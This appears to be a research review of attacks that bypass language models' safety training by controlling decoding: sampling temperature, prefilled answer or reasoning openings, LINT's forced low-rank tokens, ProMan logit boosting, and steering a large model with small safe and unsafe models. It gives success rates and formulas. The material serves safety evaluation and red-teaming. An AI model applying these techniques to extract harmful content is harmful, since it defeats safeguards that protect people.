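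A model that is about to refuse can often do so from several different openings, unlike in the three-token example, where leaving the usual opening always leads to an answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, 43% of samples at T = 2 departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, but about half of those still began with a known refusal phrase. For all seven models, Howard and colleagues could also predict very accurately whether the model would refuse from its internal activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything.

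The team also tested whether high temperatures make harmless answers harmful. They took prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding and sampled new answers at T = 2. Between 0.72% and 1.40% of those samples were harmful, depending on the model. The rate is probably low partly because many of the prompts were innocent. The result suggests that high temperature rarely leads to harmful answers where a model already answers safely, but it doesn't show how often a model gives a harmful answer once it stops refusing.

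Raising the temperature can also make the text incoherent. With Llama-3.1-8B's default top-p setting, 70.5% of completions were incoherent at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2. Howard and colleagues got usable answers from it only after switching to a cut-off method that adapts to the shape of the probability distribution. The other six models stayed largely coherent with their default cut-offs.

### What a greedy-only test misses

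A greedy test checks one output per prompt. The model refused every prompt in the high-temperature table under greedy decoding, so all of them would pass such a test. But ten ordinary samples per prompt at T = 1 produced at least one non-refusal for between 3.2% and 17.2% of the prompts.

The gap can be wider for prompts designed to break a model's safety training. Lin and colleagues tested prompts from two automated jailbreak methods. Switching from greedy decoding to BOA raised the share of prompts that produced a jailbreak from 25.0% to 39.1% for Llama 3.1 and from 13.3% to 46.9% for Qwen 3. A developer who tested only greedy decoding would substantially underestimate how many of those prompts could work.

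Some of the missed answers aren't especially improbable. Even when the search rejected any harmful answer less likely than an ordinary answer of the same length, it found one for 12.5% of the original requests to Llama 3.1 8B. Lowering the likelihood threshold by a factor of 100 million raised the share to 31.3%.

Testing at several settings can also show how well a model's safety training holds when the model doesn't follow its most likely output. Lin and colleagues ran BOA on a model that had received latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely even when someone disturbs its internal activations. They found no jailbreaks at its default setting and jailbreaks for only 2.3% of requests with top-k. The same kind of top-k search found jailbreaks for over 90% of requests to the standard Llama 3.1 8B, yet a greedy test might give the two models similar scores on plain harmful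 requests.

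## Experiments that force the opening of the answer

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the answer and the model continues from there. Changing the sampler's settings, by contrast, only makes the model more likely to begin an answer.

### Why the model continues

Let x be the request and ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k the k tokens that the attacker has fixed. Sampling then starts at position k + 1:

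y_{k+1} ~ P(· | x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k)

After the forced opening, the sampler works as usual. The model computes the same probabilities as it would if it had produced the opening itself, however unlikely that opening was, because its input doesn't record where the tokens came from.

The model could still refuse after the fixed text, but safety training gives it little practice at doing so, and the grammar of the fixed text can make it harder. After "17 × 24 is", for example, a number fits but an apology doesn't, whereas either could follow a full stop. Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) suggest in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* that many next tokens are plausible at the end of a sentence, including those that begin a refusal, while an unfinished sentence concentrates the probability on tokens that comply. They didn't measure these distributions, so this remains a hypothesis.

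Some models will abandon a harmful answer they have been made to begin if the prompt contains examples of doing so. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) fixed the first six tokens of each answer to AdvBench requests and added example exchanges to the prompt. According to a judge model, examples of outright refusal lowered attack success on Vicuna-13B only from 91.3% to 86.0%, while examples that began to comply and then changed course lowered it to 6.3%. With the second kind of example, attack success on Mistral-7B was still 84.8%. This defence has little value for open-weight models, because a local attacker can leave the examples out. The examples also made most of the models refuse more harmless requests. But the result suggests that at least some models can abandon an answer they have begun, and that they seldom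 do because a change of course is an unlikely continuation.

### The 2023 priming attacks

Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, first showed how well forcing the opening of the answer works on open-weight chat models. Earlier attacks searched for a prompt that would make the model begin by agreeing. Vega and colleagues pointed out that anyone who can feed the model arbitrary text can skip the search and write the start of the answer themselves.

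Researchers compared two kinds of opening on 485 AdvBench requests. One simply agreed to the request. The other also began the requested content and stopped mid-sentence, which they expected to make it harder for the model to refuse. A base model, instructed to signal compliance without supplying the content itself, wrote each of these longer openings in about a second. A human rater judged 35.3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses harmful with simple agreement and 90.9% with the longer opening. On Vicuna, which refused less firmly, both openings succeeded about 85% of the time according to the safety classifier Llama Guard.

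That classifier put the longer opening's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat at 66.2%, well below the human figure. It labeled as safe about a third of the responses that the human rater marked harmful, and Vega and colleagues suspect that it relied too much on phrases of apology. The human figure is also weak because one member of the team did all the rating. The rater counted a response as harmful even if the model retracted the harmful content afterward, because an attacker would already have it. Some of the responses counted as successes were very general or possibly wrong.

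Later tests on small models show how much the measured success rate depends on the judge and the number of tries. On Llama-3.1-8B, Xue and colleagues measured a prefill success rate of 73.1% by keyword matching and 22.9% by a judge model. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) tried three simple prefills per request and counted a success if any of them worked. The success rate was 22% on Gemma-7B, 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B, up to 38 percentage points higher than with a single standard affirmative opening.

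### The design of the FAR.AI study

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, published what they describe as the largest study of prefill attacks to date. It covers 23 attack strategies, most of them new, and 50 open-weight models from six providers. Each strategy is a general way of framing the opening, and none imitates the habits of a particular model. The main tests use the 179 requests in ClearHarm.

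For each request, the team produced five variants of each of the 23 strategies, or 115 prefills. The prefills for 20 of the strategies were written by an abliterated language model, one whose weights had been edited to remove the internal direction that produces refusals. Short programs made the prefills for the other three strategies by scrambling or respelling text. In total, the team made 20,585 attempts on each target model, mostly at the model's default sampling settings.

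Two judge models then read each request and response without seeing the prefill, so the attacker's own words could not raise the score. GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B rated how much the response would help someone carry out the request on a scale from 0 to 5, which the team rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Qwen3Guard 8B labeled the response harmful (1) or not harmful (0). The main results use the lower of the two scores, and an attempt succeeds if that score is at least 0.8. This requires Qwen3Guard to label the response harmful and GPT-OSS-Safeguard to rate it 4 or 5, ratings its instructions reserve for detailed guidance that is likely to work.

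Writing s(i, a, v) for the lower score on request i with variant v of strategy a, and n for the number of requests, the study reports two success rates:

best single strategy = max_a (1/n) Σ_i 1[ s(i, a, v) ≥ 0.8 for some v ≤ 5 ]

any strategy = (1/n) Σ_i 1[ s(i, a, v) ≥ 0.8 for some a ≤ 23 and v ≤ 5 ]

The best-strategy rate applies to an attacker who chooses one framing and tries it five times, while the any-strategy rate applies to one who tries all 115 prefills and can recognise a good answer. Neither rate measures the chance that a single prefill works on a single try.

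115 tries would produce some harmful answers even without an attack, so to isolate the effect of the prefill, the team also sent each request 115 times without one. They divided those responses into 23 groups of five and calculated the same two rates, using the best group in place of the best strategy.

### Results by model

These results are for the six large recent models that the paper highlights. The results for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, come from the version of the attack that skips the model's reasoning.

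| Model | Best group of five, no prefill | Best strategy | Any of 115 tries, no prefill | Any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 8.9% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning skipped | 14.5% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16.2% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |

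The best single prefill strategy succeeded on 74% to 96% of requests for every model except Qwen3-Next Thinking, and at least one prefill worked on nearly every request. For Qwen3-Next Instruct, the paper's text gives the best strategy's success rate as above 90%, but its detailed results give 87.2%.

Results without prefills show how much the attack adds. Kimi-K2-Thinking gave a harmful answer to 8.9% of requests in 115 tries without a prefill, and to all of them with prefills. DeepSeek-R1 answered 83.2% without a prefill, so the attack had little protection left to remove. The same is true of many Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 93.3% of requests in 115 tries without a prefill, far more than Howard and colleagues' results on ordinary sampling would suggest. They used different requests, made fewer tries and counted only prompts that the model had refused under greedy decoding,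 which may explain part of the gap.

Prefills also raised success rates on base models, which have had no safety training. The best-strategy rate for the 14B Qwen3 base model was 89.4%, compared with 33.5% for its best group of plain tries. Starting the answer makes a base model more likely to answer the request instead of continuing it in some other way. Some of the gain in aligned models could have the same source, although they are already trained to respond to requests. The gain is therefore an imperfect measure of how much refusal the prefill bypassed.

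On StrongREJECT, which covers a wider range of harms, the pattern was similar but most rates were somewhat lower. The best strategy succeeded on 66.8% of requests for DeepSeek-R1 and 85.9% for Kimi-K2-Thinking. Qwen3-Next Thinking was again the most resistant of the six models. The best strategy succeeded on 41.9% of requests for it, and at least one strategy succeeded on 79.6%.

### Which openings worked

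Generic affirmations, which agree to help without naming the request, succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across the six models. Affirmations that named the request averaged 47.1%. The three most successful strategies were imitating instructions from the system running the model (73.7%), inventing a scholarly source (67.5%) and introducing the requested instructions as though they were about to follow (67.3%). Openings with heavily disrupted text, such as reversed words, did poorly.

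This fits the explanation based on likely continuations. A model can follow a general promise of help with a harmless alternative, but an opening that has already introduced the subject leaves fewer ways to continue. Tests that use one stock affirmation, as many earlier studies did, can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

The ranking of strategies varied between models, and within Qwen3-Next Thinking different strategies succeeded on different requests. The most effective strategy against that model worked on about a third of the requests, but trying all 23 succeeded on three quarters. Training the model to resist only the most effective strategy would probably leave much of the weakness in place.

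### Model size

Larger models were not more robust. In the Llama 3 family, the any-strategy rate for instruction-tuned models stayed between 96.6% and 98.3% from 1 billion parameters to 405 billion. Among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, it rose with size, from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 84.4% at 235 billion. Struppek and colleagues suggest that architecture may explain the rise but didn't test this. The scoring rule could also contribute, because an attempt counts as a success only if the answer is detailed, and a small model that complies may still write a poor answer. Vega and colleagues found the opposite trend in Llama 2, where the classifier's success rate for the longer opening fell from 66.2% on the 7B model to 51.1% on the 13B model. That comparison covers only two sizes in one family, so it is weak evidence that larger models are generally more robust.

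### What changes when the model reasons first

With a reasoning model, an attacker can prefill either the chain of thought or the final answer. Struppek and colleagues normally placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning. When attacks succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen3 models, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, the harmful text usually appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, and the model often then refused in its final answer.

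Shallow alignment is a plausible reason for this pattern. The attacker hasn't fixed the first tokens of the final answer, so training to refuse at the start of an answer can take effect there, but by then the model has already written the harmful text.

In another version of the attack, the team skipped the reasoning so that the prefill opened the final answer. The table gives the any-strategy rates for three models, along with the rates for 115 plain tries under the same conditions.

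| Model | Reasoning kept, no prefill | Reasoning prefilled | Reasoning skipped, no prefill | Reasoning skipped, answer prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.6% | 25.1% | 29.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9% | 97.8% | 8.9% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 83.2% | 99.4% | 14.0% | 93.9% |

Most of gpt-oss-120b's protection came from its reasoning. When the prefill opened its reasoning, the model usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. Skipping the reasoning raised the success of plain requests from 0.6% to 29.6%, and adding a prefill raised it to 100%. The smaller gpt-oss-20b reached 99.4% in the same test. Without a prefill, the other two models in the table produced far fewer harmful responses when they didn't reason, probably because much of the harmful text had been in the reasoning itself. Newer Qwen models still reasoned when the attack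 tried to skip that step.

The model gpt-oss-120b resisted prefilled reasoning only when the attacker used general-purpose openings. After studying how it responded to borderline requests outside the test set, the team wrote a prefill in the style of the model's own safety assessments. This prefill succeeded on 92.2% of requests without skipping the reasoning. A similar prefill for Qwen3-Next Thinking succeeded on 54.8%, compared with 32.4% for the best general strategy. Cutting the reasoning short as well raised the rate to 83.8%, so the any-strategy rate of 75% for that model is not an upper limit.

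Brůna and colleagues varied the reasoning and the opening of the answer separately. They gave three models 100 AdvBench requests under six conditions. The models had either no inserted reasoning or a complete piece of harmful reasoning before the answer, and each was combined with no fixed answer opening, a generic opening, or one that named the request.

| Fixed answer opening | Harmful reasoning inserted | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
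|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| None | Yes | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Generic | No | 78% | 19% | 1% |
| Generic | Yes | 99% | 65% | 1% |
| Names the request | No | 83% | 56% | 1% |
| Names the request | Yes | 97% | 76% | 0% |

Inserted reasoning had no effect by itself, but it made a fixed answer opening much more effective on two of the models. Because the inserted reasoning ended with a complete sentence, the model could still begin its answer with a refusal unless an unfinished opening was also added.

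Differences in design and scoring may explain why the first two rows seem to conflict with the high success rates that Struppek and colleagues got by prefilling the reasoning alone. Brůna and colleagues supplied finished reasoning and judged only what the model wrote next. Struppek and colleagues supplied the start of the reasoning, let the model write the rest and counted harmful text wherever it appeared. If a model reasoned harmfully and then refused, only Struppek and colleagues would count the attack as a success.

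Brůna and colleagues tested all three models through hosted interfaces, and only DeepSeek V4 Flash is open-weight. It also judged every response, including its own. A team member rechecked 100 of those verdicts and agreed with 92. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost completely, which shows that a deployed system can withstand these openings, but a test through an interface can't show whether the resistance comes from the model's own training or from other safeguards the provider may run.

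Brůna and colleagues suggest that the resistance may come from an ability to recognise inserted text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this ability by asking eight models whether they wrote their earlier turns in a conversation. According to Brůna and colleagues' summary, the ability is inconsistent and shallow across models but is emerging in recent Claude models. To resist the attack, a model that notices a prefill would still have to refuse because of it.

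### Whether harmful reasoning followed by a refusal should count

Struppek and colleagues count a response as a success if the reasoning contains detailed harmful content, even when the final answer refuses. There is a strong case for this rule on open-weight models, because the attacker runs the model and can read the harmful reasoning despite the refusal. When the team read successful attacks, they found that the harmful parts were typically well organised, often as numbered steps or working code, rather than loose notes.

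The rule suits a hosted service less well, because the user sees only the refusal if the provider hides the reasoning. It also counts a model that refuses in the end the same as one that complies throughout, although only the first has retained some of its safety training. Reporting the two outcomes separately would help developers decide whether to change how the model reasons or how it answers.

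The disagreements between the judges suggest that the way success is judged affects the measured rates. With prefilled reasoning, the best strategy against Qwen3-14B succeeded on 91.1% of requests according to GPT-OSS-Safeguard and 98.3% according to Qwen3Guard, though each judge's best strategy may have been a different one. When both had to accept the same response, the rate fell to 55.3%. With the reasoning skipped, it was 89.4%, close to the separate figures. GPT-OSS-Safeguard had explicit instructions to count harmful content followed by a refusal, while Qwen3Guard applied its own categories, so they may have disagreed about mixed responses. This can't be the whole explanation, because the judges disagreed more about DeepSeek-R1 when the team skipped its reasoning. Still, requiring both judges to agree probably excludes some responses that an attacker would find useful, and this may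 explain part of Qwen3-Next Thinking's apparent robustness. The best strategy against that model succeeded on 87.7% and 97.2% of requests according to the separate judges, but only 32.4% when both had to agree.

### Limits of the evidence

Most requests in the FAR.AI study are for general information and need little reasoning. Struppek and colleagues expect prefills to work on specialised technical requests too, but they didn't test any. They note that success rates and the quality of the answers might differ.

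The study also relies entirely on automated judges. The team inspected responses by hand and found that the judges made a few errors in each direction, which they think don't change the overall pattern. Their view is reasonable for differences as large as 8.9% versus 100%, but less so for small differences between strategies or for the reasoning models on which the judges disagreed.

No one checked whether the harmful answers were correct, which would have required sensitive expertise. Struppek and colleagues expect most of them to be correct because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. That inference is weakest when the attack changes how the model works. For example, skipping gpt-oss-120b's reasoning made it less accurate on mathematics problems.

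## Experiments that force less likely words partway through

Unlike a prefill, which fixes only the opening of an answer, enforced decoding can override the sampler at any point and make the model continue from a word it ranked low. This is usually done where the answer turns back towards a refusal. The method relies on the refusal being just the most likely response, since the less likely ones may still include an answer.

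### Answers further down the ranking

Suppose someone asks the model that refuses mathematics to work out 17 × 24. The table lists the model's six most likely first words, with invented probabilities. It also shows the sentence the model would write if the sampler had to start with each word and then always took the most probable token.

| Rank | First word | Probability | Resulting sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
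| 1 | Sorry | 70% | Sorry, I can't help with mathematics. |
| 2 | I | 25% | I'm not able to do calculations. |
| 3 | Perhaps | 2% | Perhaps a teacher could go through this with you. |
| 4 | Multiplication | 1% | Multiplication has a long history. |
| 5 | The | 0.8% | The product is easiest to find by splitting 24 into 20 and 4. |
| 6 | We | 0.2% | We should each do our own homework. |

Greedy decoding produces only the first sentence. Random sampling would start with "The" about once in 125 tries, but trying words in order of rank reaches it on the fifth. The difference grows for rarer words. If a word has one chance in a million but ranks 300th, trying words in order takes only 300 attempts. The search by Lin and colleagues, by contrast, discards any answer below a probability threshold.

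The model may also stop partway. After the fifth sentence, it might write "17 × 20 is 340. However, you'll learn more by doing the rest yourself." An attacker can delete the second of these sentences, try the words the model ranked below "However", and find one that leads to "17 × 4 is 68, so the product is 408."

### How LINT decides where to intervene

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Make Them Spill the Beans!*, automated this process in a program called LINT, short for "LLM interrogation". It repeats three steps until the whole response addresses the request:

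1. The model writes a complete response without interference.
2. The program finds the sentence where the response stops answering the request, and discards everything from there on.
3. The model writes many alternative next sentences, each starting from a different word in its ranking, and the program keeps the one that best addresses the request.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues designed the program to intervene rarely because they expected constant forcing to make answers unclear or irrelevant. The text still makes sense after one unlikely word, but a long run of them produces text unlike anything the model would normally write, and the model's predictions become less useful. An attacker who chose every word would also need to know the answer already.

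Banning negative words misses some refusals and rejects some useful sentences. In the mathematics example, a ban on "sorry", "can't" and "not" removes the first two sentences but accepts the third, which is still a refusal. It would also reject "17 × 24 is not 400 but 408". When the team used such a rule to choose sentences for Llama-2-70B, the first attempt succeeded on 14 of 50 requests, compared with 47 for the full method. Using a classifier trained to detect harmful text instead succeeded on 34. Its weakness is that many sentences in a harmful answer look harmless when read alone.

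### Success rates and running time

The 50 requests came from a public red-teaming competition held in 2023, which also supplied 50 example answers to each. Two automated classifiers screened the responses. At least two team members then compared each response with the examples and judged whether it was relevant, complete and clear.

| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within five attempts |
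|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 88% | 94% |
| Vicuna-13B | 96% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-2-13B | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-2-70B | 94% | 100% |

The classifiers alone would have given every model a rate of 100%, partly because LINT keeps only text that the target model classifies as harmful. The human check makes these rates more credible than those from keyword matching, although the raters were on the team that built the attack.

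The paper's abstract compares a 92% success rate for LINT with 62% for earlier jailbreaks. The 92% is an average over five models, but the 62% comes from one method, the adversarial suffix of Zou and colleagues, on Llama-2-70B. On that model, LINT succeeded on 94% of requests at the first attempt, while GPTFuzzer, which repeatedly alters known jailbreak prompts, succeeded on 50%. Within five attempts, both older methods reached 92% and LINT reached 100%, so LINT's main advantage was needing fewer attempts.

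LINT was also faster than GPTFuzzer and the suffix method, though by less than the 10 to 20 times stated in the abstract. A successful LINT attack on Llama-2-70B took about 200 to 230 seconds on average, depending on whether the team also fixed an affirmative opening. GPTFuzzer took 1,093 seconds and the suffix method 2,111, roughly 5 and 10 times as long. Searching fewer alternatives from a fixed opening cut LINT's time to 139 seconds, about 8 times faster than GPTFuzzer and 15 times faster than the suffix method.

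The attack needs less access than these tests used. In *On Large Language Models’ Resilience to Coercive Interrogation*, a later version of the paper, Zhang, Shen and colleagues note that an attacker needs only the ranking of possible next tokens, not their scores. Three OpenAI models available in 2023 showed the top five tokens at each step, and LINT succeeded on 76%, 76% and 46% of requests to them. With the same five-token limit, it succeeded on only 8% of requests to Llama-2-70B, so a provider could have weakened the attack on some models by showing a shorter list. But adding a fixed affirmative opening raised the Llama-2-70B rate to 66%, so much of the deeper search on this model apparently served to find a compliant opening.

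All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the attack success rates may not apply to current ones. The FAR.AI study of prefills covers much newer models, but it forces only the opening of the response, so it can't show what later interventions would add.

### What the later interventions add

Across the five models in the table, successful responses needed an average of 2.4 to 3.0 interventions, counting the one at the start. The first token was by far the most common place to intervene, as shallow alignment would predict. The later interventions were spread fairly evenly through the responses, and the models typically wrote 74 to 90 tokens of harmful text after each one before needing another.

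When Zhang, Shen and colleagues intervened only at the first token, the attack's success rate on Llama-2-70B fell from 94% to 52%. Qi and colleagues forced the openings of responses from the 7B version, and success levelled off at a similar 57%, although they used different requests and judges. These results suggest that safety training in Llama 2 had some effect well beyond the first few tokens.

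There are two reasons for caution. A model with no safety training might also wander off the subject or stop early, and later interventions would repair those answers too. Running LINT on a base model would help separate the effect of safety training from this ordinary drift. The two versions of the attack may also have differed in more than the number of interventions. Successful single interventions used words ranked about 13th on average, while the lowest-ranked word in each response from the full method averaged about 247th. A gap this large could mean the single-intervention version searched fewer alternatives.

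### Changing the probabilities directly

*On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes ProMan (from "probability manipulation"), a logit-steering attack that adds a positive number δ to the logit of a chosen token, without searching for alternatives. On Vicuna-7B, two small values of δ produced harmful answers to 2.7% and 17.3% of requests. The rate was 91.2% once δ was large enough to guarantee the chosen token, and increasing δ further did not change the rate.

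ProMan forces a short affirmative opening, which has the same effect as a prefill. It also checks the rest of the answer for six negative words, and whenever the model is about to write one, it forces an opposite instead. For example, "I can't help with mathematics" would become "I can help with mathematics", and the model would continue from there.

The team tested four models on the 520 requests in AdvBench. These are the shares of responses that a judge model classified as harmful:

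| Model | Word reversal only | Reversal and one-word opening | Reversal and three-word opening | Three-word opening only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 68.1% | 85.4% | 91.2% | 80.8% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 50.4% | 56.0% | 86.5% | 83.9% |
| Marcoroni-7B | 71.2% | 83.1% | 88.7% | 83.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, community fine-tune | 30.4% | 33.3% | 68.7% | 64.2% |

The three-word opening accounted for most of the effect, and word reversal added only 3 to 10 percentage points. Reversal appeared to add 12 to 51 points when measured by keyword matching, but it removes several of the words on the keyword list.

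Forcing an affirmative first word appears to have added only about 3 points on the Llama 2 model, because the 33.3% in the table seems to include word reversal, which reached 30.4% without any forced opening. This fits the prefill experiments, in which vague agreement worked much less well than an opening that introduced the subject. The model was a community fine-tune of Llama 2, so the result may not hold for Meta's own chat version.

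The judge makes all these figures less certain. It was Marcoroni-7B, one of the four targets, so it graded its own answers. It also read each response without the request. Reversal can turn a warning into an endorsement, and a judge might reasonably label the new text harmful even if it doesn't help an attacker.

ProMan had higher harmful rates than an adversarial suffix on all four models. However, the team optimised the suffix on Vicuna and another family of models, then reused it on the other three targets, so the comparison is weak evidence about how ProMan would compare with a suffix made for each target. Making even this one suffix took about 12 hours on two high-end graphics processors, while ProMan needs no such preparation.

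### Restricting the answer to a format

Developers often need output that another program can read, such as a number or a form with fixed fields. To guarantee it, a sampler can set the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescale the rest. If A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of a token i in A is

p′(i) = p(i) / Σ_{j ∈ A} p(j)

A format rule forces a token by removing the alternatives, whereas ProMan raises one token's probability until the others have almost no chance of being chosen. In the four-token example from the start of the report, "408" had a probability of 0.5%. If the format allows only digits, "Sorry", "I" and "The" are removed and the probability of "408" rises to 100%. A format that also allows a refusal would keep "Sorry" as an option.

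The restriction applies at every position, so unlike a prefill, it also prevents the model from returning to a refusal later. It doesn't always require access to the weights, because some hosted services let users specify a format. But a format controls only the form of an answer. A model asked to multiply two 12-digit numbers in a digits-only format would have to write digits whether or not it could do the calculation.

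### Recalled or invented

Zhang, Shen and colleagues take their results as evidence that safety training hides harmful knowledge without removing it. They conclude that anything harmful a model has learned remains available to someone who can force its output.

One argument in their favour is that LINT contributes little to the text. Choosing one of 1,000 alternatives conveys at most as much information as a three-digit number, and LINT does this about three times in a response of more than 200 tokens. The selector checks only whether a sentence addresses the request, not whether it is correct. Nearly all the content must therefore come from the model. The team also found that different models gave similar answers to the same question, and took this as a sign of shared knowledge. In a small test, Llama-2-70B correctly gave the email addresses of three of the paper's authors.

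Content that comes from the model can still be false. A model forced to begin an answer will write a plausible one if it has nothing to recall. Zhang, Shen and colleagues assume that the model knows the true answer, and their raters judged relevance, completeness and clarity. Similar answers across models could reflect a misconception common in the training data, especially as four of the five models belong to the Llama family or derive from it. About 20 of the 50 requests asked for persuasive, abusive or false writing. Success on those requests shows that the model will write such text, but often there is no hidden fact for it to reveal.

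ProMan's test on personal data gives clearer signs that the models invent answers. Zhang, Guo and colleagues asked for the email addresses and phone numbers of people named in a public collection of emails, and counted any string with the right format as a leak. By that measure, the attack succeeded 88% to 100% of the time. But the four models gave four different email addresses for the same person. Some strings from other answers appeared on web pages, and one phone number was in the training data. The models can therefore reproduce real data, but a matching number doesn't necessarily belong to the person in the question.

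Forcing can also introduce errors directly. In one of the paper's examples, word reversal changed a model's correct statement that a practice was illegal into a claim that it was legal in many countries. The model then based the rest of its answer on that claim.

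## Experiments in which small models steer a large one

ProMan raises the logits of words that the attacker chose beforehand. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking instead adjusts the large model's logits at every token using the difference between the predictions of two small models, one that refuses harmful requests and one that answers them, so the attacker doesn't need to pick words, search through alternatives or write an opening.

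### Origins in controlled text generation

The arithmetic comes from research on making models less offensive. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steered GPT-2 with two fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. They trained one, the expert, on comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the other, the anti-expert, on toxic comments. At each step they computed

z_new = z + α × (z⁺ − z⁻)

where z is the steered model's logits, z⁺ the expert's, z⁻ the anti-expert's, and α the strength of the steering. A token ends up with a high probability if the steered model and the expert both favour it and the anti-expert doesn't.

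Liu and colleagues gave 10,000 harmless prompts to GPT-2 and sampled 25 continuations of each. Without steering, 52.0% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Steering cut this to about 12%, whether the expert and anti-expert were as large as the steered model or much smaller. Steering also cut the rate from 51.5% to 11.1% on a small version of GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through an interface that revealed the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

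The formula can serve harmful purposes as well as good ones. In another experiment, a pair of models, one trained on positive film reviews and the other on negative ones, could push text towards either sentiment, depending on the sign of α. Liu and colleagues warned that people could use the technique to generate hateful text.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, derived the same arithmetic from the training objective introduced earlier, which rewards good answers and penalises divergence from the starting model. The model that maximises this objective is

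π_tuned(y | x) = (1 / Z(x)) × π_base(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. Turned around, the formula recovers a reward from any tuned model and its base:

r(x, y) = β × log [ π_tuned(y | x) / π_base(y | x) ]

This works even if the developers never used a reward in training. The ratio reflects what fine-tuning changed, so a researcher can compute it from a small pair of models and apply it to a large base model to imitate a large fine-tuned model that nobody has trained. Doing this exactly would require summing over every possible answer, which no computer could finish. Mitchell and colleagues therefore rescale the probabilities at each token, an approximation that ignores how each token affects the rest of the answer.

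Mitchell and colleagues tested emulated fine-tuning on three families of models, with GPT-4 as the judge. Steering a large base model with a pair of small models closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between a small tuned model and a large tuned one. This suggests that an attacker who steers a large model this way keeps much of its knowledge. They also trained one small model purely to be helpful and another purely to be harmless, then moved smoothly between the two behaviours by changing how much each one counted in the formula. Whoever runs the sampler can therefore choose how cautious the large model is.

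Proxy-tuning, published in 2024 by a team that included some of the DExperts researchers, also applies the difference between a tuned and an untuned small model to a large one. According to Zhao and colleagues, its inventors tested it on knowledge benchmarks. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking uses the same arithmetic, but its large model already refuses harmful requests, and only one of its two small models does.

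### The rule and a worked example

For each possible next token v, given the request and the answer so far, the attack computes

P_new(v) = (1 / Z) × P_strong(v) × [ P_unsafe(v) / P_safe(v) ]^a

P_strong is the large aligned model's probability for the token. P_unsafe and P_safe are the two small models' probabilities, and the ratio P_unsafe / P_safe is above 1 for tokens that become more likely when a small model loses its safety training. The exponent a sets how strongly the ratio affects the result, and Z rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In logarithms, the rule adds a × (log P_unsafe − log P_safe) to the large model's log-probabilities, which is the DExperts formula with the small unsafe model as the expert.

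Suppose the large model and the small safe model both refuse to answer mathematics questions, while the small unsafe model has been fine-tuned to answer them. For simplicity, assume only two first tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer.

| | Refuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Large safe model | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Small unsafe model | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Small safe model | 0.90 | 0.10 |
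| Ratio of small unsafe to small safe | 0.11 | 9 |
| Steered large model, a = 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Steered large model, a = 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

At a = 1, the rule multiplies 0.05 by 9 and 0.95 by 1/9, giving 0.45 and 0.106. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.81 and 0.19. The odds of an answer rise 81-fold, from 1:19 to more than 4:1.

Dividing by the small safe model's probabilities removes what the two small models have in common, including many of their mistakes. Suppose the answer so far is "17 × 24 is", and both small models give the wrong product, 398, a probability of 0.6 and the right one, 408, a probability of 0.4. The large model gives 408 a probability of 0.9. The ratio of the small models' probabilities is 1 for both products, so the steered model also gives 408 a probability of 0.9. Multiplying by the small unsafe model's probabilities alone would have lowered this to 0.86.

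The correction fades for the same reason. The small models' predictions converge later in the answer, so the ratios move towards 1 and the output depends increasingly on the large model's own predictions. If the large model starts to refuse again, the small models' predictions may diverge and steer it away from the refusal. A prefill applies no such correction after its last token. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as an automated variant of prefilling, in which the small unsafe model supplies a suitable opening for each request.

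Without the shared vocabulary that the attack requires, the multiplier meant for "Sorry" might land on an unrelated word.

Very small probabilities cause another problem. Suppose the large model gives a nonsense token a probability of 0.001, the small unsafe model gives it 0.0001 and the small safe model gives it 0.000001. Neither small model has learned much about such a rare event, but the ratio of their probabilities is 100. In the example above with a = 1, the nonsense token would get about 15% of the total probability. Mitchell and colleagues warned of this in emulated fine-tuning and tried leaving unlikely tokens unadjusted. The mildest version of this filter reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but two stricter versions raised them to about 0.35. Liu and colleagues avoided part of the problem by applying top-k or top-p to the large model first, so steering could not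 bring back its unreliable low-probability tokens.

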